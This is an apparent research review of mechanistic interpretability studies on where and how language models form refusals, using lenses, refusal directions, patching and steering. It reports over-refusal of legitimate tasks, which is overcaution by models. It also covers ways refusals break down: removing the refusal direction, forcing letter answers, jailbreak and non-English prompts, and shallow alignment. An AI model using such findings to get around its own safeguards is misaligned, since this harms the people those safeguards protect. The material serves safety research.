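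Even an accurate lens can show a leading word that later layers will replace. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to base models reading Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. A common word such as "I" leading at layer 3 therefore probably has little to do with refusing. The relevant layer is the one after which the word remains the top prediction.

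### Words of tone in the middle layers of Llama 2

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues were among the first to use the lens on refusals. They applied the raw version to the last prompt token of Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers. The first layers produced meaningless words. Around layers 16 to 24, the top tokens were positive in tone for harmless requests and negative for harmful ones. The remaining layers turned them into the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

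The base version of the same model lacked this step. When Zhou and colleagues ended its prompts with a line break to resemble the chat format, the middle layers gave similar formatting words, such as "answer", for harmless and harmful prompts. This contrast is part of why they think safety training connects recognised harm to a refusal.

To compare models they measured how similar the middle-layer guesses are across harmful prompts. For each of $N$ prompts, they took the $k$ tokens that the lens ranked highest at layer $\ell$. They counted the number of prompts $f_\ell(t)$ in which each token $t$ appeared, kept the set $T_\ell$ of the $k$ most frequent tokens, and averaged their shares:

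$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}$$

With $k = 2$ and four prompts, the guesses might be "unfortunately, sorry", "unfortunately, cannot", "unfortunately, sorry" and "danger, sorry". The two most frequent tokens, "unfortunately" and "sorry", each appear for three of the four prompts, so the consistency is 0.75. If every prompt gave the same two tokens, the consistency would be 1.

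Zhou and colleagues set $k$ to 5 and averaged the result over eight middle layers. Models with more uniform predictions in these layers complied with harmful requests less often. Across models, the average had a correlation of −0.516 with the compliance rate on plain harmful requests and −0.810 with the rate on jailbreak prompts.

With only seven models, a correlation of −0.516 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.24). The stronger figure comes mostly from a gap between two groups. The three Llama chat models had consistencies of 0.54 to 0.81 and complied with fewer than 5% of the jailbreak prompts. The four Vicuna and Mistral models had consistencies of 0.25 to 0.48 and complied with 48% to 73%. The main results table has one Mistral model's figures in the wrong columns, but a second table shows where they belong. Among the Vicuna and Mistral models, higher consistency did not go with less compliance.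 Anything else that sets the Llama chat models apart, such as more safety training, would produce much the same correlation. So would wording all refusals alike, since a model with a single stock opening will tend to have similar predictions in the layers leading up to it.

### "Sorry" takes the lead late in Qwen2.5-7B

Howard and colleagues tracked two words through the 28 blocks of a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took 17 of its greedy-decoded refusals to harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I", as did 87 of the model's 91 refusals to the benchmark's harmful requests. At each block, they used the raw lens to find the rank of "sorry" and of the word that starts the refusal clause, which was "cannot" or the first part of "can't" or "don't".

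"Sorry" never ranked first before block 22, where it led in 14 of the 17 refusals, and by block 23 it led in all 17. The clause word was less regular. It led in none of the refusals at block 18, 10 at block 22, and only 15 at the final block. In nine of the ten refusals that Howard and colleagues plot in detail, it first took the lead between blocks 19 and 27. The final count should have been 17, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked word. Two near-ties, tipped by small numerical differences between runs, would explain the discrepancy.

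These blocks lie more than three quarters of the way up the model. But "sorry" is the third token of the answer and the clause word is the seventh, so both measurements come after the answer has begun. When the model predicts "sorry", it has already written "I'm", which could still have led to "I'm happy to help". When it predicts the clause word, it has written "I'm sorry, but I", and almost any language model would continue that with a negative, whatever the user had asked. The remaining choice is mostly between "cannot", "can't" and "don't", which may be why this word settles at such varied depths. Howard and colleagues caution that the layer at which a refusal word becomes the leading prediction is not a causal decision point. The ranks show where the wording of the refusal settles, but the refusal itself could have been under way since the prompt.

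Other work also finds refusal wording in late layers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B to separate questions the model refused from ones it answered wrongly, then passed the probe's direction through the output matrix to score each token. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as", the model's most common refusal opening. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) presents evidence that layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B carries the wording of a refusal more than the type of request that prompted it. The title of *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a paper on the multilingual model Sarvam-30B, suggests a similar result.

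The Qwen3-1.7B result suggests that a probe on a late layer may be accurate partly because the model has nearly chosen its opening word by then, and the probe can detect it. This may also be true of Howard and colleagues' refusal classifiers, although the one for Qwen2.5-7B detected some refusals with unusual openings.

This approach works only if refusals and answers start with different words, and in the reasoning model studied in *First Token Matters* (2026), they do not. Such models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and that text tends to start the same way whatever follows. The paper sorted responses to harmful requests by whether the model eventually refused, then used the logit lens to trace the ranks of "I" and "Sorry" against those of "Okay" and "Alright". In the deep layers, "Okay" and "Alright" rose to the top in both groups, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. In the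 paper's printed example, "Okay" had a probability of 64% at layer 31 and 55% at layer 32. Someone using these ranks to predict the outcome would have expected compliance every time, even for the responses that ended in a refusal.

### When the answer has to be a letter

Multiple-choice questions separate the refusal from its opening word more sharply, because the prompt specifies what the first word should be. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. They ran each question in two formats on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The original format had four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter. For the other, they removed the options and, where necessary, reworded the question so that it stood alone.

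Llama answered each open question ten times and Qwen eight times, and refusals were counted by phrase matching. Llama refused in about 10% of its answers and Qwen in just over 1%. When the models had to answer with a letter, they almost never refused, and the top token was nearly always A, B, C or D, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its open answers. Llama chose the correct letter about as often on questions that it mostly refused in open form as on questions that it never refused, so those refusals did not reflect ignorance.

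To follow refusal through Llama's layers, Epifantsev and colleagues tracked the token "I", which began 99.5% of the model's refusals on the open questions and 1.7% of its other answers. *SDialog* (2025) had earlier reported a probability of 0.95 for "I" as the first token after harmful requests in a sister model, Llama-3-8B, which supports the choice. For Qwen3-8B they used "I" or "As", which began 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other answers. Unlike the words that Howard and colleagues tracked, these are first tokens, so they applied the lens at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

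On open questions, the tuned lens showed the probability of "I" in Llama rising gradually from about layer 11 to layer 25 of 32. It rose more for questions the model mostly refused than for those it never refused. In the letter format, "I" stayed near zero at every layer. The probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, and followed the same path whether or not the model would have refused the open question. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast in later layers, with the letter rising at layers 22 to 25 and the refusal token rising gradually over layers 16 to 35.

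Part of this contrast may come from the lens. Epifantsev and colleagues trained a separate tuned lens for each format, and a lens trained only on prompts that lead to letters will learn to favour letters at every layer. The near-zero values for "I" in the letter format are therefore weak evidence about the middle layers. This problem does not affect the gap between mostly refused and never refused open questions, because they used the same lens for both. A single lens for both formats might have been feasible, since Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on a base model worked nearly as well on its chat version.

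A measurement that doesn't use a lens gives better evidence that the refusal failed to form. Epifantsev and colleagues computed a refusal direction from refused and answered prompts in another dataset, BeaverTails, and measured how closely the hidden states for the WMDP questions aligned with it. At layer 11 of Llama, the mostly refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction in open form and 0.035 to 0.038 in the letter format. Harmless control prompts scored about 0.03, nearly the same as the hazardous questions in the letter format. Clearly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so the hazardous questions produced a fairly weak refusal signal even in open form. A format that suppresses this weak signal might not suppress the refusal signal from a blunter request. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between formats had the same sign but was close to zero, and it was based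 on only 67 refused questions.

### Does the letter push the refusal out?

Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter is a fast process that suppresses the slower build-up of a refusal. To test this in Llama, they scored each attention head by how much its output directly raised the logits of A, B, C and D, and disabled the ten highest-scoring heads. (Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel and each gather their own information.) On held-out questions that Llama mostly refused in open form and answered correctly by letter, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the probability of "I" rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. When they instead disabled ten random heads from the same layers, both probabilities changed little.

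The test with random heads rules out general damage as the explanation, but "I" could also have risen simply because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1. Suppose the four letters started with a combined probability of 0.97, and disabling the heads lowered each by the same proportion until the other tokens' share had grown from 0.03 to 0.20. The correct letter would then fall from 0.77 to about 0.64, and "I" would rise from 0.0075 to 0.05 if the other tokens all grew by the same proportion. This matches the reported figures without any special relation between letters and refusals. The random heads cannot rule this out because disabling them did not lower the letters' probabilities. Checking whether "I" gained more than ordinary openings such as "The" would help.

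Removing the letter's heads in Qwen3-8B left the letter largely unaffected and did not bring back the refusal token, so Epifantsev and colleagues limit their causal claim to Llama. Even in Llama, refusal recovered only slightly, with "I" at 5%, so the model would rarely begin its response with that word.

The layers also don't fit very well with a race between refusing and picking a letter. The heads that Epifantsev and colleagues disabled are at about layers 24 to 31, well above the layers where the letter rises. On open questions, the refusal token "I" starts to rise at layer 11, before any letter rises in the lettered format. If the letter overtook a refusal already in progress, "I" should rise for a few layers in that format and then fall. Instead it stays flat from the start, and the hidden states already differ along the refusal direction at layer 11. Whatever holds the refusal back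 therefore seems to act before the model picks a letter.

The instruction to give only a letter is the most likely cause. On 154 items that Llama mostly refused as open-ended questions, "I" had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt showed the options without any instruction. With a sentence presenting the task as multiple choice, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52. When the prompt also included the instruction to give only a letter, "I" fell to about 0.05 and the correct letter rose to about 0.75. The result was the same for three different wordings, and whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's turn.

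An experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests how an instruction could have this effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens showed the permitted answers to a multiple-choice question reaching the top ranks in the first half of the layers, while the choice among them came later. To check this, they copied a hidden state into a multiple-choice run from a run on a different task, where the permitted answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still replied with a letter when they patched an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when they patched a later one. The model therefore settled the type of answer before the answer itself. Pythia is a base model and the experiment involved no refusals, but if chat models work the same way, a demand for a letter could exclude "I" from the candidates before the model has processed the question's content.

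## Which layers and prompt positions cause the refusal

Probes and lenses only read hidden states, so finding the ones that bring about a refusal takes patching or steering.

### What a changed answer proves

Suppose a model answers "How to make a cake?" but refuses "How to make a bomb?" Copying a hidden state from the bomb run into the cake run tests whether that state is sufficient to cause a refusal. Replacing that state in the bomb run with its counterpart from the cake run tests whether it is necessary.

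A patch can help locate the refusal only if it leaves out some of the positions where the two runs differ. Patching all of them gives the remaining layers exactly the other prompt's states, so the model must predict the other prompt's first output token. Before the first layer, this means replacing "cake" with "bomb", which turns one prompt into the other. At later layers, the patch must also cover any later positions where the hidden states differ. The states before the changed word are identical because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

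A patch that changes the first token of the response may not change the rest, because every later token attends to the prompt again, including the positions and layers that the patch didn't change.

Steering supports weaker conclusions because the added vector is an average over many prompts. If adding it makes the model refuse, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal at that strength, but that strength may exceed anything that occurs in a normal run. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control, since a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt an answer.

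### The refusal direction and where the search for it looked

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues searched for a refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all since superseded. For each layer $\ell$ and post-instruction position $i$, they averaged the hidden states $x_i^{(\ell)}$ over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and took the difference:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmful}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \in \text{harmless}} x_i^{(\ell)}(t)$$

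Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested them on 32 more harmful prompts and 32 more harmless ones, and kept the vector with the strongest control over refusal that met three conditions. Adding it to harmless prompts had to push the average log-odds of a refusal above zero, removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

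Adding the chosen vector at the layer it came from, at every token position, made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the vector's direction throughout the network sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, so those refusals depended on it.

| Model | Layer chosen | Depth | Token position |
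|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | Last prompt token |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | Last prompt token |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 50% | Last prompt token |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 53% | Last prompt token |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 56% | Second-to-last prompt token |
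| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 58% | Last prompt token |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 62% | Last prompt token |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 63% | Last prompt token |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | Last prompt token |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | Last prompt token |

The median depth is 56%, but the table doesn't show where refusals form. The search only considered post-instruction tokens, so it could not have selected a token in the request itself. It also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction found there might only represent the refusal's first word, and the layer selected for Qwen 72B is just below that limit. Even across the three sizes of Llama-2, the depth follows no pattern (44%, 65% and 26%). And since the vector acted on every token, it may have had its effect at a different position from the one it came from.

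The strength of the effect also varied between models. On the validation prompts, adding the vector gave Llama-3 8B average log-odds of refusal of 7.7, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%. For Llama-3 70B the average was 0.13, or about 53%. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, which would fit Gemma's warning about yoga.

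### Different refusals have different directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too incomplete to answer, and of requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals on safety grounds formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or ability formed another. The safety direction doesn't account for every refusal. Removing it left 30% to 50% of the refusals in the second cluster in place.

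Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. As the steering grew stronger, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as an appeal to policy or a request for missing details.

Part of this similarity follows from the method. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects have little room to differ. The directions also overlap. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of length 2 along one also moves the hidden state by 1 along the other, so a strong push along any of them also moves the hidden state substantially along whatever they share.

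A single direction captures mistaken refusals less well than justified ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. For harmful requests, one direction captured about 80% of the variation among the refusal directions for different tasks. The directions for mistaken refusals varied from task to task, and their average had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. In the middle layers, a wrongly refused translation request lay close to other translation requests and away from the refused harmful ones.

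### The token after the harmful word

None of this shows where in the prompt a refusal starts. To find out, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied hidden states from a harmful prompt into a matched harmless one. They began with the bomb and cake questions in Qwen2.5-3B. At each position, they replaced the states of three consecutive layers at a time and checked whether the model wrote a full refusal. With some patches, the model wrote "I'm", the first word of the refusal, but continued with "happy".

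They then repeated this for 40 pairs, aligned on the harmful word. Patches at the harmful word worked from the earliest layers, because they amount to changing the word. The next token, a question mark in the example, is the same in both prompts, so copying it in the first layers does nothing. Copying it in the middle layers produced the peak refusal rate. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last prompt token. For tokens further from the harmful word, copying worked best in deeper layers, as one would expect if attention passes the information to later tokens while the computation moves through the layers.

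A second experiment compared the two positions on 160 pairs in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. When the patch covered one token and three layers, patching the token after the harmful word made Llama refuse in over 60% of cases at the best layers, compared with about 30% for the last prompt token. When the patch covered six tokens, the last position was about as effective as the other, and slightly more effective in Qwen.

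Hu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its refusal in the middle of the prompt and that the last token holds a weakened version. They acknowledge that their evidence concerns only sufficiency. They copied only from harmful prompts to harmless ones, so it is unknown whether the model needs that middle token to refuse a harmful prompt.

They also built a monitor on this idea, which scans all the prompt's tokens in a band of middle layers. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts, it caught 98% of plain harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13% for a fixed refusal direction at the last token. That comparison exaggerates the importance of position, because the monitor has up to 20 million trained parameters and the fixed direction has none. An ordinary linear probe caught 93%.

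### What would reconcile this with the template tokens

Other studies place the refusal at the template tokens after the request. Arditi and colleagues found their directions there, although they searched only those tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses.

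In a short question about a bomb, the token after the harmful word is also the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues read the model's representation of harm. Copying a state that encodes harm into the harmless run can cause a refusal even if the state does not itself encode a refusal. The template tokens attend to the copied state, and the layers above can turn it into a refusal as they would for any harmful prompt. On this reading, Hu and colleagues triggered the process near its start, and Zhao and colleagues observed its result.

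Patching the last prompt token has a weak effect because it leaves the request and the other template tokens in their harmless state. The last token still gathers information from them in later layers, as does every token of the answer.

The six-token result fits both accounts. In these two model families, the template puts five tokens after the request, so a six-token patch ending at the last prompt token covers those five and the last token of the request. In short prompts, that request token is often the one after the harmful word, and Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement to this overlap.

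The tested windows were one, three and six tokens long. A window of five would be more informative because it would cover only the template tokens. If copying those tokens made the model refuse as often as copying the token after the harmful word, the template tokens would hold a complete refusal signal of their own. The reverse test would copy the token after the harmful word but hold the template tokens at their harmless values in every layer. If the refusals disappeared, the signal would have to pass through the template. Testing requests in which the harmful word comes early would also help, by separating that word from the end of the request.

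### Sarvam-30B: harm in the middle layers, refusal at the end

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* traces the process past the prompt and into the answer. It studies Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. All but the first are mixture-of-experts layers, which replace the MLP with 128 smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through six of them. The paper starts from the observation that multilingual models often comply with requests in other languages that they would refuse in English.

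Kompella and Mahajan paired harmful requests with harmless counterparts in English and five Indian languages. They computed a harm direction for each layer and language from the prompts' hidden states. They computed a separate refusal direction from refused and answered requests, at the point in the output where the model either refuses or answers.

A failure to recognise harm does not seem to explain the difference between languages. At layer 11, the harm directions of the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English one. But a hidden state's position along the harm direction only weakly separated refusals from compliance. The gap between the two groups was largest at layer 9, where it reached 0.95 standard deviations.

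The refusal direction was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The refusal direction's length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, so Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model writes the refusal in later layers. Some of that growth is expected because hidden states generally get longer as layers add to them. One direction was taken from the prompt and the other from the output, which could partly explain why they are nearly at right angles.

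They then tested whether the harm direction causes refusals. In the first test, they added it at layer 10 during a single pass and used the logit lens to track the log-probability of a refusal token through the later layers.

| Layer | Without steering | With steering at layer 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6.05 | −4.35 | +1.70 |
| 12 | −10.60 | −8.98 | +1.62 |
| 14 | −17.51 | −16.89 | +0.62 |
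| 18 (output) | −38.39 | −39.70 | −1.31 |

The push had faded by the output, and pushing at several layers at once did not reach the last four layers either. But a log-probability of −38 is a probability of about 2 in 100 million billion, so the model was not going to write a refusal word at that point with or without steering, perhaps because it was due to write something else there, such as the start of its reasoning. The test shows only that one push can't make a refusal word likely at that point, and the middle layers may still have a large influence on the eventual answer.

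In the second test, Kompella and Mahajan added the direction to the newest token at every step of the output. At layer 10, this made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) and 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size restored refusal in about 13% of the harmful cases. When they compared layers at the same strength setting, the direction restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. These percentages would fit samples of about 15 requests per layer, which is few enough that chance could explain the difference between the two layer 10 results.

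Kompella and Mahajan take the drop after layers 11 to 12 as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying there. But the same push might also have less effect at layer 14 than at layer 5 because fewer layers remain to act on it and, if hidden states grow with depth, because it is weaker relative to them. Scaling the push to the length of the hidden state at each layer would address only the difference in relative strength.

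They also conclude that the refusal takes shape over the course of generation. This is plausible for a model that reasons in writing, because a push towards "harmful" may put words about danger into the reasoning, and those words then influence everything after them. But steering at every step also applies the push many times instead of once, so the two tests differ in the total amount of steering as well as its timing. Steering only the first few dozen tokens and then scoring the complete answer would help to separate the effects of amount and timing.

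The last layer can still affect whether a model refuses, as well as how it words its response. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each part of the network contributes to the score of the refusal token. In layer 18, the experts raised it by 9.5 and attention lowered it by 8.9. When they halved that layer's attention output, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Doubling the experts' output instead degraded the text.

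The experts may also explain the difference between languages. At layer 11, each Indian language shared with English five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harmful prompts, but at layer 18 it shared at most two. A harm signal common to all the languages could therefore feed into late components that safety training shaped mainly in English. The study found only a correlation and did not test this explanation by swapping experts.

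The claims about timing are based on this one reasoning model. The study's second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ran without reasoning, so it could only be used to test the results for the late layers. There, it also had one component that promoted refusal and another that opposed it about equally. A language model judged whether answers were refusals, and its judgments agreed with phrase matching on 38 of 39 outputs.

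### Do the late layers decide?

If a small part of the late layers made the decision, changing that part should reverse it. Maskey and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the output of one attention head at the last token of a refused prompt with its output from an answered prompt. The three most effective heads, in layers 29 and 30 of 32, each turned 3 of 49 over-refusals into answers. None of the 15 heads they list changed any of ten refusals of harmful requests.

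All the reversals came from late layers, but they were rare, and picking the best heads out of many overstates their effect. Zero reversals in ten attempts is also weak evidence that a head has no effect, since a head that worked a quarter of the time would still score zero in about one experiment in eighteen. Maskey and colleagues infer that many components produce the refusal together. They report that steering the whole hidden state at layer 30 lowered over-refusal from 55% to about 18%, much more than any single head did. Disabling ten heads in the multiple-choice experiment on the same model had also restored very little refusal.

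Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, found seven cases where Qwen3.5-VL-27B, which has 64 layers, refused one version of a request and answered another that differed in a punctuation mark. They then copied whole hidden states from the answered version into the refused one at layers 51 to 55. Copying only the state at the punctuation position changed nothing. Copying the state at the last prompt token removed the refusal in four cases, or five at layer 55. Copying the states at all 22 tokens from the punctuation mark to the end of the prompt removed it in all seven, and in seven new cases at layer 52.

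Part of the perfect score was guaranteed if the two versions are identical up to the punctuation mark. The 22 tokens then include every position where the versions differ, so the first output token had to change. The result shows that the rest of the answer changed too, even though the layers below the patch still held the refused version's states.

The result for a single position, four or five out of seven, is more useful. Either information was still reaching the last prompt token after layer 51, or the model began to comply and then went back to refusing as later tokens attended to the request. A further experiment favours the second explanation. Xu and colleagues copied the last two positions in the opposite direction, from a refused prompt into an answered one, at each of the 64 layers. They measured how far this moved the logits for the first output token towards those of the refused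 prompt, where 100% is a complete match.

| Layer | Median shift over 13 cases | First output token now matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 | 3% or less | 0 |
| 33 | 13% | 0 |
| 37 | 40% | 4 |
| 45 | 47% | 6 |
| 48 | 60% | 8 |
| 50 | 80% | 9 |
| 52 | 88% | 12 |
| 64 | 100% | 13 |

By layer 52, the last two positions almost completely determined the first token. This makes it more likely that the holdouts in the first experiment reverted to refusal later in the answer, but the evidence is only suggestive because that experiment used different cases and copied in a different direction.

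The table also shows why probes can mislead about timing. In the same model, a refusal direction separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC above 0.95 by layer 31, yet copying the last two positions at layer 33 moved the first token only 13% of the way. The direction predicted the outcome well before those two positions held enough information to produce it on their own. That information reached them gradually, from about halfway to four-fifths of the way through the layers.

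### Stopping an answer is easier than starting a refusal

The results of patching depend on its direction. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B questions with two options, A and B. They asked for the answer in one version of the prompt and told the model to refuse to reveal it in the other. Because the requests were harmless, the researchers could match the two versions closely.

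When the model refused, a linear probe could still read the correct option perfectly. Copying the activation at the last prompt token from the answering run into the refusing run, at layer 22 or 26, made the model give the correct answer every time, though half of these outputs also contained refusal wording. Copying it from the refusing run into the answering run, at layer 16, reduced the rate of correct answers to 50% and produced no refusals. The model stopped answering altogether, and refused in 84% of cases, only when the patch covered the last three positions. Replacing a single head's output, or only the attention or MLP output, had no effect in either direction.

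Liu and colleagues conclude that a refusal needs support from several positions. As a control, they told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, and patching one position was then enough in both directions. But either answer is a single token, whereas a refusal is a sentence. A patch at the last prompt token directly controls only the first word, and each later word attends to a prompt that still contains the request for an answer. The asymmetry might therefore be due to the length of a refusal rather than anything specific to refusing. A control in which the model had to write a fixed harmless sentence could test this.

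A similar asymmetry appeared on a small, selected set of harmful prompts. Patches that made the model answer worked throughout the late layers, while patches that restored a refusal worked in earlier layers but quickly lost their effect in later ones. This loss matches the decline in Sarvam-30B after layer 10, although the models and methods differ.

### Training methods put refusal in different places

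These differences between models may come from how developers trained them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* tests this by training the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each: on example answers, on examples that include reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The training prompts came from the same two sources, but ORPO used a somewhat different set because it needed pairs.

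The study measured how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie at each layer, relative to the average length of the hidden states. In Llama and Qwen, this distance peaked at about layers 22 to 30 after training on plain examples or with ORPO. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In Llama, the component with the largest effect was a single attention head after training on plain examples and an MLP in the last layer after training with reasoning. ORPO spread the effect over many MLPs.

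Patching whole layers had the largest effect in the late layers for every model and method. Late patches have an advantage in this test because they include the output of all the layers before them, and so hold more of the finished refusal. Steering, however, worked better at earlier layers. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal at layers 22 to 26 cut the success rate of adversarial prompts by 18.8 percentage points, while steering at five later layers cut it by 5.8. For Qwen trained on plain examples, the figures were 28.2 and 10.8.

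These results come from single training runs of fairly small models, and the measurements are somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the Gemma ORPO model twice with the same settings, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

### Settling a refusal and wording it

An intervention can change how a model refuses without changing whether it does. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* shows this in Gemma-2-9B, using questions about the model itself that it already declined or deflected, such as a request for its safety guidelines. At layer 20 of 42, Khindkar and Povarova added the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and neutral prompts. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when a random direction was added. The model still refused in over 80% of cases. Where it had introduced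 itself as an AI assistant, it now declined to provide anything "that could be used to harm others". The test used only ten prompts, but the increase appeared in all of them.

The wording of a refusal is therefore partly determined before the last few layers, where the logit lens first shows it. A direction in the middle of the network can set the reason given for refusing, and later layers turn that reason into particular words. The late layers can also affect the decision itself, since changing the attention output of Sarvam-30B's last layer changed whether it refused.

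A model may settle on refusing before it settles on the wording of the refusal. The wording is fixed once changes to the hidden states no longer affect what the model writes. Patching hidden states from harmless prompts into harmful ones does not separate these two points, because it changes both whether the model refuses and what it writes. Copying states between two prompts that the model refuses in different words would isolate the wording.

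The choice between refusing and complying may have two parts, blocking the answer and producing a refusal. When Liu and colleagues copied the last prompt token of a refusing run into an answering run of Llama-3.1-8B, the model never gave the correct answer, but it produced a proper refusal only 17% of the time.

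## Why safety training changes mostly the first few output tokens

A base model answers most harmful requests, while its chat version, after safety training, refuses them. In the models that researchers have measured, this training changes predictions most at the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A model with deep safety alignment would go back to refusing even if its answer started harmfully.

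### Comparing two models token by token

To find where training has changed a model, Qi and colleagues gave the chat version and the base version the same prompt and the same partial answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

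Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

An invented example with two possible outcomes at each position gives a sense of scale.

| Position | Outcome | Chat model | Base model | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
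| Token 1 | Refusal opening | 0.96 | 0.05 | +2.837 |
| Token 1 | Anything else | 0.04 | 0.95 | −0.127 |
| Token 20 | "the" | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.053 |
| Token 20 | Anything else | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.048 |

The divergence is 2.71 nats at token 1 and 0.005 at token 20, over 500 times less.

Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harm. They then compared how the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, both since superseded, predicted each token of these answers. For both models, the two versions' predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later.

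At token 20, both models have 19 tokens of a harmful answer in their context. The low values there mean that the chat model continues such an answer much as the base model would. They don't measure how the models differ at token 20 of a refusal.

A low divergence at each token can also add up to a large difference over a whole answer. Suppose that at each token of a harmful answer, the chat model has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence is then only 0.04 nats per token, but over 100 tokens the chat model would switch in 87% of answers and the base model in about 10%. To rule this out, researchers have to let a model continue from a compliant start and count how often it switches to a refusal.

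### What a refusal opening does to a base model

Llama-2-7B-chat began 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' answers with openings like these and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 then judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
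|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
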